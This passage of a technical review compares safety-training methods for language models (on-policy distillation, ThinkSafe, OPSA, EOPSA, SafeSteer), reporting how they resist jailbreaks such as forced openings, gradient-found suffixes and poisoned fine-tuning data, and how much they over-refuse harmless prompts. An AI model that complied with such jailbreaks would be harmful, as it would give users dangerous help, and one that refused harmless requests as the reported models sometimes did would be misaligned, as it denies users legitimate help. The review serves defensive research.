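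This is modest evidence that recovery depends more on content than on style, because the questions concerned everyday preferences, such as kinds of video game, and the study didn't train models to recover. Developers can also make synthetic examples less abrupt. *SafeRI* (2026), which trains models that take both images and text, cuts an unsafe response just before its first clearly risky token and adds a phrase such as "I should stop here" before the safe continuation.

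*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of fixed and sampled openings. During reinforcement learning, a guard model checks the current model's reasoning token by token. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, the program cuts it at that point and stores it. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward if its final response is safe. The store holds at most 256 openings, and new ones replace the oldest, so the openings are recent but not strictly on-policy.

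The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that each model resisted. Training for all three columns used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and the fixed openings follow RECAP.

| Starting model | No supplied openings | Fixed openings | Model's own recent openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
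| Qwen3, 8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

The model's own recent openings worked best in every case, though their advantage over fixed ones was small for the Llama model. Which model wrote the openings can't explain the whole difference. The fixed unsafe openings all came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before safety training, yet that model still did 16.4 points better with openings collected as it trained. One possible reason is that these openings came from a more recent version of the model. Another is that the program cut them where the reasoning first became unsafe, while the fixed ones had a set length. The mix of openings and ordinary prompts also differed.

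The comparison may also understate what fixed openings can do, because RECAP's code was not public and the researchers had to rebuild it. In their version, fixed openings slightly reduced Qwen3's resistance to attack, whereas Peng and colleagues reported a gain of about 10 points for a smaller Qwen3 model. Training on the model's own failures probably helps, but these results don't show how much.

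Sampling also leaves gaps when the guard model fails to recognize unsafe reasoning. In a check of 2,935 partial reasoning texts, the guard missed 904 unsafe ones, and such texts would never enter the store. Self-ReSET still did better than fixed openings on a test that disguised harmful intent within apparently harmless reasoning, although most of the attacks still succeeded. The Qwen-based model resisted 23.5% of them, compared with 2.0% with fixed openings, and the Llama-based model resisted 37%, compared with 10.5%.

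## Distillation on the student's own responses

On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on every token it writes, including any that follow a harmful opening, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for the finished response.

### The algorithm and its loss

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current student write a response $y$ to each prompt $x$, sampling one token at a time.
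3. Run the teacher over the prompt and the student's text. One pass gives its next-token probabilities at every position, so the teacher doesn't have to write anything.
4. At each position, measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
5. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce that distance, and return to step 1 with the updated student.

With the reverse KL as the distance and $\pi_T$ as the teacher, the loss is

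$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The loss for SFT on the teacher's text is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The student writes $y$ in the first loss, and the teacher writes it in the second. The first loss also compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every possible token, while the second uses only the token the teacher wrote.

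Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many implementations score only the token the student wrote, using $\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$. Averaged over the student's own samples, this score equals the negative of the reverse KL. Training then makes tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose that the student answers "Sure here is" to the request for help breaking into an email account, and that only two tokens are possible at each position.

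| Text so far | Student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score | Reverse KL over both options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sure | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 | 2.09 |
| Sure | here | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Sure here | is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The update makes "Sure" much less likely. After "Sure", it also makes "here" less likely and the other option, perhaps "but", more likely. It leaves the probability of "is" unchanged, because the teacher would also have written "is" at that point. If the student had begun with "I" instead, the score would have been $\ln(0.99/0.40)=+0.91$.

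Now suppose the teacher writes "I can't help" and the student gives those tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The SFT loss is $0.92+0.36+0.11\approx1.38$. Reducing it raises the probability of "I" as the first token, which makes "Sure" less likely. But the example doesn't train the student on what to write after "Sure".

### From small translation models to Qwen3

Two papers from June 2023 developed the method for language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) drew directly on DAgger in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and called their general version GKD. One setting controls what share of the training text the student writes, and the rest comes from a fixed dataset. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, and the students had between 77 and 800 million parameters. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much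 as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school math.

In Gu, Dong and colleagues' *MiniLLM* (2023), each token's score also includes the scores of all the tokens after it. In the example above, "Sure" would get −4.79 instead of −4.09, because it led to a state where the student made another poor choice. Most later versions leave out these later scores, so the student learns what to write in a state but gets no credit for avoiding that state. However, the summed scores vary a lot from sample to sample. They also favored short responses so strongly that students learned to write nothing. Gu and colleagues fixed this by adjusting for length.

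*On-Policy Distillation*, a report that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025, helped to show how little compute the method can need. It built on a result from the Qwen team. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the team's 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% when it was trained instead with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines started with a similar model that scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts, and raised its score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute.

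Another experiment in the report is closer to safety work. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat responses, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher, brought the score back to 83%. The model's knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. A developer could try to restore weakened refusals in the same way.

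### Passing safety from one model to another

*Can Native Safety Travel?* provides the cleanest comparison of on-policy and off-policy distillation for safety. The teacher, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and learned safe behavior during pretraining, from web pages its developers had rewritten as safe text, refusal dialogues or educational articles. It still refuses harmful requests after further fine-tuning, but it is weak at most other tasks. The researchers distilled it into SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, and then fine-tuned the result on grade-school math to measure how much of the safety remained. All the models in the table also trained on the same instruction-following and safety data.

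| Teacher | Author of the distillation text | Attack success before math training | Attack success after | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | Student | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SafeLM | Student | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

The last two rows share a teacher, a starting student and a set of prompts, and both students learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token. Most comparisons, including Fu and colleagues' comparison of on-policy self-distillation with ThinkSafe, change both who wrote the text and the kind of feedback. Here, the only other difference besides who wrote the text is that the on-policy version used reverse KL and the off-policy version used forward KL, which could account for some of the gap.

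After the math training, the on-policy student was safer than the other student on all four benchmarks of harmful requests. The two had been almost equally safe before it, so the advantage is that safety lasts better, not that the model refuses more often at first. On-policy text is not enough by itself, because a teacher whose own safety came from ordinary fine-tuning gave the student no extra durability (second row of the table).

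In a separate test, the protection shrank as harmful examples replaced more of the math examples. With none replaced, attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time against the on-policy student and 38.4% against a model with ordinary safety training. With 10% replaced, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upward there was no real difference between the two models.

SafeLM could also teach larger models from another family, though these tests had no off-policy version for comparison. After math training, attack success was 11.57% for a distilled 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 18.74% for one with ordinary safety training. Llama splits text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers grouped tokens that covered the same words. When they paired tokens by position instead, attack success rose to 23.58%, which was worse than without distillation.

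*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) uses distillation to repair a model trained on a dataset in which an attacker has hidden harmful examples. The dataset also teaches a useful skill, such as writing database queries. The defender trains the compromised model with two teachers, the original safe model for harmful prompts and the compromised model, which has the skill, for ordinary tasks. The defender doesn't know which chat template (the fixed text placed around a user's message, including any system prompt) the attacker used.

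Attacks on the compromised Llama 2 model succeeded about 62% of the time. After repair with the model's standard chat template, the rate fell to 2.1–2.4% whichever template the attacker had used, and the model kept its database skill. But those tests used the same template as the repair. When Guo and colleagues switched one repaired model to a minimal template, attack success rose to 19.7%. The original model's rate under that template was 18.6%, so the student seems to have inherited this weakness from its teacher. Repair also worked much less well when the defender used the minimal template and the attacker used the standard one. Even with the full training set, 26.0% of attacks succeeded.

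Despite the title, the published algorithm trains the student on stored examples and never has it write a response. The study is therefore evidence for learning from a safe teacher's probabilities at every token, but it doesn't show that training on the student's own text helps.

### Fresh samples and a signal on every token

Several experiments help separate the effect of training on the student's newly generated text from the effect of getting a training signal on every token.

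Thinking Machines compared two training signals, with the student writing the text in both cases. It trained a model on math with reinforcement learning, then used that model to teach a copy of the starting model by on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score, and distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the teacher had already learned the strategies that reinforcement learning had to discover. Still, it shows that a signal on every token can make learning much faster without changing who writes the text.

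GKD varied the source of the training text while the teacher scored every token. On grade-school math, once the student generated more than 25% of the text, accuracy generally rose as its share increased. On summarization, on-policy training with 5% of the articles beat standard distillation with all of them. Together with the SafeLM comparison, this is good evidence that training on the student's own text helps even when the training signal is equally detailed.

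The student's responses may not have to be generated fresh during training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) defines offline on-policy distillation as a method in which a fixed version of the student writes all the responses before training and the teacher scores them once. *Lightning OPD* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, with four times the training efficiency of the standard method. Zhao and colleagues also found that fixed student responses beat fresh ones for most pairs of models.

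These results seem to conflict with the severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw when a model trained on its own stored responses. Thinking Machines similarly found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered responses made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The kind of training signal probably explains the difference. Unlike an SFT update, a distillation update is zero wherever the student matches the teacher, no matter how old the text is. Having the teacher score every token can therefore make up for some of the harm of stale data. A direct test for safety would keep ThinkSafe's stored responses but have every token scored by the copy of the model that was told to refuse.

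*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2026), a study by the AI infrastructure company Baseten, tested both factors on safety data. Kirkby and O'Neill wrote a short constitution based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts about violence and privacy, without showing it the constitution. In the self-distillation runs, the teacher was a copy of the model that was given the constitution. The test used 50 nonsensical questions from unrelated fields, which a model should challenge rather than answer. Training on harmful requests doesn't directly teach this, so the test measures generalization to a new kind of behavior.

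Only on-policy self-distillation improved the model. Training on text written by the teacher didn't help, even with a signal on every token. Neither did reinforcement learning, which used the student's own text but gave only one score per response. The improved model also answered sensible versions of other questions from the benchmark, so it hadn't just learned to object to everything.

The result fits the thesis well, but the evidence is limited. With 50 questions, the standard error of a rejection rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. The reinforcement learning run also used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The token score equals the reverse KL only on the student's own samples, so having the teacher write the text probably changed the loss as well.

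*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a small experiment by the independent researcher nrehiew, varied the teacher instead. nrehiew trained one model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning to fix bugs with as few edits as possible, then used each to teach a fresh student by on-policy distillation. On new kinds of bug, the two students did about equally well, solving 80.0% and 78.7%. On a general coding benchmark, the SFT-trained teacher scored 28.6% and its student 29.7%, while the other teacher scored 32.0% and its student 31.4%. nrehiew concludes that the source of the text matters a lot and the teacher perhaps less than expected. But the students' coding scores are in the same order as their teachers', and each student scored closer to its own teacher than to the other student, so the teacher's weaknesses seem to carry over.

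### Unreliable feedback on unusual text

On-policy distillation depends on the teacher giving good guidance on text it would not have written. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Once a phrase has appeared several times, even a good model gives another repetition the highest probability. A low reverse KL means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behavior, which is why Thinking Machines calls the measure "unhackable", but the teacher can also assign a high probability to bad text.

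Gu and colleagues addressed this problem by sampling each token from a mix of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with a 20% weight on the teacher. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a separate model to imitate such a mix, so the teacher doesn't have to run during sampling. Both methods produce text that is no longer strictly on-policy but that the teacher can judge better. Li, Qiang and colleagues did much the same with coding agents by letting the teacher take some of the turns.

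The problem gets worse as responses get longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the quality of the teacher's signal fell steadily further into the response, and that training became unstable at late tokens before earlier ones. This should matter less for short refusals than for long reasoning. Developers can also train on partial responses, because the teacher can score each token before the response is finished. The students in *Can Native Safety Travel?* wrote at most 256 tokens.

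A particular risk for safety is that the teacher may itself tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, like the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested. Such a teacher would give "Sure" a low probability but give much of what follows a high one, as in the last row of the three-token example.

### Teachers that are too different or have nothing to add

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues separately distilled two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models with similar math scores into the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. When trained with the other teacher, the student eventually reached a similar overlap but remained less accurate. In successful runs, the overlap rose from 72% to 91%.

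When the initial overlap was too low, brief SFT on the teacher's responses made on-policy distillation work. Off-policy data can therefore be useful in a first stage, even if on-policy data is better later. *Lightning OPD* adds that the same model should be the teacher in both stages, because changing teachers biases the updates.

A teacher can also be too similar to the student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate an earlier version of itself, which erased all of its gains. Distilling from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same family had almost exactly the same effect, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student copied the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not that was an improvement.

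A safe teacher with weak reasoning could do similar damage. *Can Native Safety Travel?* limits this damage by using safety prompts for distillation and adding ordinary instruction data. Without the instruction data, the 3-billion-parameter Llama student's average accuracy fell from 51.10% to 47.35%, and its safety became less durable.

### Self-distillation that removes doubt

Using a copy of the student as the teacher avoids most differences in style, but the extra information in the teacher's prompt can degrade the student's reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On hard math problems, the model normally wrote about 13,000 tokens per response, including 182 expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe". When its prompt included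 the correct solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, with 9 such expressions.

On-policy self-distillation taught the student this confident style without giving it the solution that justified the confidence. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Penalizing words of doubt during reinforcement learning also lowered accuracy, though by less, which suggests that losing those words caused part of the drop from self-distillation.

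Off-policy training had the same problem. SFT on 800 correct responses that the model wrote with the solution in view cut its AIME score from 54.79% to 20.21%, while SFT on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered it only to 51.04%. The same model wrote both sets, so the larger drop came from seeing the solution while writing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss, from 50.0% to 30.0%, after SFT on the model's own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed.

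The harm depends on the task. In chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types, self-distillation shortened responses and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters more when problems are varied and unfamiliar. They also found that updating the teacher with the student made the results worse, since each became more confident by copying the other. Fu and colleagues' safety method avoids this by keeping the teacher frozen.

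Giving the teacher extra information doesn't always improve its guidance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from partial solutions containing an error and compared continuations chosen by the student with those chosen by a copy of the student that could see the answer. The copy's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher an unrelated solved problem worked better than showing it the correct final answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the extra information helps when it conveys a skill, not because it contains the right answer.

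The instructions used in safety training differ in the same way. A constitution states general principles, which a student can learn to apply without having them in its prompt. An instruction that says a particular request is harmful is more like the answer to a math problem. A teacher with that instruction has no reason to consider whether a borderline request might be innocent, and a student that copies the teacher may stop considering this too. This would probably lead to over-refusal, even with on-policy sampling.

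## Refusals written in advance and refusals sampled during training

Comparing refusals that a model wrote before training with answers it gives during training requires using the same prompts for both. Fu and colleagues did this with five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They took the prompts from SafeChain, a set of 40,000 harmful and harmless requests that Jiang and colleagues released in 2025.

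### Three ways to train on the same prompts

SafeChain pairs each request with a response from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. SFT on these pairs teaches the student the larger model's way of reasoning along with its safe answers.

ThinkSafe uses refusals that the student model generated in advance under an instruction to refuse. For harmless requests, the student model generated its responses without any added instruction.

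OPSA, an on-policy self-distillation method from Fu and colleagues, trains a student model to match the token predictions of a frozen copy of the starting model on responses the student generates during training. The copy receives a strict instruction to refuse when the request is harmful, and an instruction to answer fully, without refusals or safety warnings, when it is harmless. The loss at each token is the average of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the copy and the student.

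Before ThinkSafe, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in December 2024, also had a model write its own safety data. A reasoning model received the company's safety rules with each request and wrote out reasoning that applied them. Another model filtered the results, which were then used for SFT with the rules removed from the prompt. Reinforcement learning followed, so the method trained on stored responses first and newly sampled ones later.

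### Choosing the teacher's instruction

OPSA can teach refusal only if the instruction changes what the frozen copy does. To check this before training, Fu and colleagues define the teacher flip rate of an instruction $c$:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests tested}}$$

Suppose the frozen model complies with 80 of 100 harmful requests, and adding the instruction makes it refuse 60 of those 80. The flip rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Requests that the model already refuses can't flip but still count in the total, so the rate is useful for comparing instructions for one model but not for comparing models.

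Sampling refusals during training achieves little when the teacher is poor. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions for the teacher, and Fu and colleagues tried three of them in small training runs on three models. The weakest, "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently," flipped 9–19% of requests from compliance to refusal, depending on the model. The strongest, which also ruled out partial help, safer versions and academic discussion, flipped 54–78%. After training with the weakest instruction, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still gave harmful responses to 73.0% of requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 5.1% after training with the strongest.

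In all three models, the higher an instruction's flip rate, the less harmful the model was after training. This suggests a link, but for each model, three instructions would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper also shows a matching rise in over-refusal, although they say there was none. Between the weakest and the strongest instruction, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% to 23.5% in the smallest Qwen3 model and from 0% to 19.0% in the next smallest.

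### Results on five models

The table gives averages over the five models, using the strongest instruction and the full set of prompts. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful responses and two for refusals of harmless prompts. Accuracy covers math, science and coding.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score | Accuracy |
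|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 67.2 | 68.3% |
| SafeChain (larger model's responses) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 74.5 | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe (own responses, stored) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 85.7 | 64.8% |
| OPSA (own responses, live) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 89.7 | 67.9% |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 4.00 points in safety and 3.04 in accuracy. The safety tax, meaning the accuracy lost relative to the starting models, was about 4.5 points for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 0.4 for OPSA.

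The larger safety gain, about 11 points, came from replacing SafeChain's responses with ThinkSafe's, both of which were written before training. The two sets differ in more than who wrote them, because ThinkSafe's instruction requires a refusal, while a SafeChain response only has to be safe. Training on SafeChain even raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful responses from 27.3% to 34.0%.

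OPSA's safety advantage over ThinkSafe also varied by model. It was 8.85 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only 0.30 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With OPSA, the 8-billion-parameter model gave slightly more harmful responses than with ThinkSafe (1.9% against 1.1%) and refused fewer harmless prompts (6.2% against 8.1%). The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave fewer harmful responses with OPSA (3.9% against 13.8%) but refused more harmless prompts (11.9% against 4.6%).

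The gain in accuracy is less reliable than it looks from the average. OPSA led by 8.7 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 4.5 on GPQA, a science test, but by only 0.9 and 1.5 on two math tests. It was slightly behind on a second coding test. HumanEval has just 164 problems, and each model gave one answer per problem, so the standard error for a single model is about 3 points. Training on SafeChain also raised the largest Qwen3 model's HumanEval score from 82.9% to 92.7%, though nothing in that data should make a model better at programming.

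### Forced openings and reworded requests

Fu and colleagues then attacked the trained models with 159 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates over the five models.

| Attack | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Models on which OPSA did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 5 of 5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3 of 5, with one tie |
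| Human-written jailbreaks | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 3 of 5 |
| Iterative attacker | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 2 of 5 |

OPSA has a clear lead only against forced openings, where no attempt succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models. The iterative attacker, which revises its prompt after each failure, did better against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Against human-written jailbreaks, OPSA helped the Qwen3 models and hurt the DeepSeek ones. The largest Qwen3 model gained the most, with at least one jailbreak template working for 90.6% of harmful requests after ThinkSafe and 61.6% after OPSA.

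This pattern fits the earlier argument that on-policy training covers unfamiliar text within a response but not unfamiliar prompts. The starting models complied often, so early rollouts must have contained many harmful openings for the teacher to correct. The forced opening was also mild. It was a single sentence about giving the user clear instructions, placed at the start of the model's reasoning, and it contained nothing harmful.

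### Why the first tokens matter most

Fu and colleagues took 500 responses that the smallest Qwen3 model gave to harmful requests before safety training. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of its instructed copy to see where the teacher's corrections fall. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was large at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a title or bold text.

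The student's divergence from the teacher stayed high throughout the response after ThinkSafe, but fell after OPSA. Fu and colleagues conclude that SFT weights all tokens evenly and controls the decisive ones only loosely. This explanation is plausible, but OPSA trains the student to reduce almost exactly this divergence, so the lower divergence was expected.

An experiment that varied rollout length gives stronger evidence. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by self-distillation and stopped each rollout after a fixed number of tokens. The starting model handled 54.4% of harmful requests safely. Training on only the first 32 tokens raised this to 80.3%, about five-sixths of the gain from training on up to 512 tokens, which raised it to 85.1%. With up to 1,024 tokens, the rate fell to 82.8%.

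Liu and colleagues also measured how often the teacher can recover from a harmful answer the student has begun, which they call the teacher rescue rate. The student writes the first $t$ tokens, the instructed teacher writes the rest, and a guard model judges the whole response. The share of safe responses fell as the student wrote more, and at the start of training it was below 75% once the student had written 256 tokens. So the early tokens are also where the teacher can still give a useful correction.

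### What else differs between ThinkSafe and OPSA

Besides sampling live, OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in getting richer feedback through distillation. It also trains on harmful requests for which ThinkSafe's filter found no safe response, and its teacher is instructed to be helpful on harmless requests, an instruction ThinkSafe lacks. That instruction alone might explain why OPSA refuses fewer harmless prompts.

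In one appendix ablation, Fu and colleagues tried forward KL, reverse KL and the average of the two on the smallest Qwen3 model. The safety scores were 88.8, 88.5 and 88.2, compared with 82.7 for ThinkSafe, so the direction of the KL doesn't explain the gap. All three versions sampled responses during training and scored every token, so the ablation can't separate the effects of those two factors. Runs with less data can't separate them either, but they show that OPSA's advantage doesn't depend on one dataset size. OPSA led at every size from 10% to 100% of the prompts on two models, and in 46 of 48 combinations of harmful and harmless prompt counts.

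Liu and colleagues ran both methods again, along with others, on two Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. These are averages over the three:

| Method | Feedback | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | None | 57.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| ThinkSafe (stored) | Tokens to copy | 81.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
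| GRPO (live) | One score per response | 88.1% | 9.7% | 65.9% |
| Basic self-distillation (live) | Every token | 84.4% | 5.4% | 66.8% |
| OPSA (live) | Every token | 92.9% | 9.9% | 66.4% |
| EOPSA (live) | Selected tokens | 95.1% | 9.0% | 67.6% |

OPSA was again safer than ThinkSafe, but its other two advantages disappeared. It refused three times as many harmless prompts and was equally accurate. Differences in setup may explain some of the change from the earlier results. Liu and colleagues used each method's official code, and the original ThinkSafe trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Fu and colleagues had updated all the weights for both methods. The benchmarks also differed. Still, most of the evidence that live sampling lowers the safety tax now comes from one set of experiments.

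In another test, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe stopped 91.0% of attacks on average and OPSA stopped 85.7%. OPSA's lower average is due to one attack, which uses the model's gradients to find text that makes a compliant opening likely when added to the prompt. ThinkSafe stopped 88% of these attempts and OPSA 63%, although OPSA did somewhat better against two iterative attackers. Each attack was tested on only 100 requests, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 25 points is hard to attribute to chance.

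*PolicyAlign* reports a clearer benefit for general ability, but its baseline is weaker. In its self-distillation method, a copy of the model is given a written safety policy and acts as the teacher, while the student trains on its own rollouts. The baseline is SFT on a stronger model's safe answers. Across three models, SFT lowered average scores on knowledge, science and math by 3.5 to 5.8 points, while self-distillation did not lower the average for any model. The self-distilled models also answered 89–90% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, compared with 73–82% after SFT.

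Reinforcement learning with a judge given the same policy falls between the two. It lowered general ability by less than one point, but the models answered only 79–86% of the harmless questions. This suggests that live sampling protects general ability even with one score per response, and that feedback on every token helps more with over-refusal. None of these runs used refusals that the student had written in advance, so they don't show that data like ThinkSafe's would have done worse.

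### Requests the model won't refuse even when told to

When refusals are written in advance, a request drops out of the training set if the model complies despite an instruction to refuse, because the filter discards its response. Benchmark averages hide this weakness. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it occurs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was meant to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88% of the total) had no acceptable refusal. These are probably the requests on which the model most needs training.

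Retrying with stronger instructions, in up to four stages, reduced the share of requests without a refusal to 0.20%. Pairing each failed request with a generic refusal that the model wrote for another request takes less compute.

Training on the nearly complete set of refusals made the model much safer, but also made it refuse many safe questions. Refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training requests were about politics. But refusals of the safe questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent generalization to other kinds of harm may be a general tendency to refuse. The result shows that a model can overgeneralize from text it wrote itself. It doesn't show that the recovered refusals caused the over-refusal, because the training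 set for this run contained no harmless requests.

Adding harmless requests helped, but the results depended on which model wrote the responses. For these examples, López-Ávila and colleagues used a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's at every token. The trained model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe questions when the responses came from SafeChain's larger model and 5.2% when it had written them itself, though the latter modestly increased unsafe responses. Because the prompts were almost identical and the loss was the same, this comparison is a better test of authorship than the one between ThinkSafe and OPSA, although only the model's own responses were filtered. A likely reason is that the penalty best preserves behavior on the text it is applied to, and another model's text differs from what the trained model will write in use. Both sets of responses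 were stored in advance, so the benefit did not require sampling during training.

The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. López-Ávila and colleagues also rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones on the same subject. Adding these to the training data reduced refusals of similar harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

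Live training keeps every request, including those the instructed copy would itself comply with. On those requests, the copy's probabilities favor compliance, so the student receives a misleading correction where ThinkSafe would have had no example. With Fu and colleagues' strongest instruction, the smallest DeepSeek model still gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of HarmBench requests. After training, 25.0% of the student's responses were harmful, so corrections on some requests seem to have carried over to others.

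### The cost of correcting every token

An instruction to refuse also changes the teacher's vocabulary, tone and length, and a loss on every token trains the student to copy all of these. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL, and that 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. In one response to a jailbreak, the student's likely next word was "Then", while the teacher's was "But", which is a turn toward refusal. A little earlier, the teacher had favored "handle" over "approach", a difference unrelated to safety.

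Their method, EOPSA, trains only on tokens where the change concerns a turn toward refusal, the user's intent, or a risk. A language model compiles lists of such words before training. EOPSA also keeps rollouts short until the teacher can steer longer ones back to safety. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it trained on about 7 tokens per response instead of 654. The share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 83.5% to 91.2%. Average accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.7%, which is a small change relative to the variation between runs. Before any safety training, it was 62.8%.

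Which tokens are trained on matters more than how many. When Liu and colleagues limited training to about 2% of the first 128 tokens, choosing them at random gave 80.4% safe handling, choosing those with the largest KL divergence from the teacher gave 85.3%, and choosing by meaning gave 90.0%. So a large divergence is an imperfect sign that a token matters for safety.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict the correction in another way. They keep every position in the response but compare probabilities for only 50 words or word pieces, a set $\mathcal{S}$ that their teacher uses heavily when it refuses:

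$$L_t=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The teacher $\pi_T$ is a copy of the model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse every request, including harmless ones, without any special instruction. Training uses just 100 harmful requests. Extending the loss to the whole vocabulary lowered average math and coding scores by 0.4 to 3.9 points across four models, so restricting it to part of the vocabulary does protect other abilities. Over-refusal is the obvious risk with this teacher, but the main benchmarks did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

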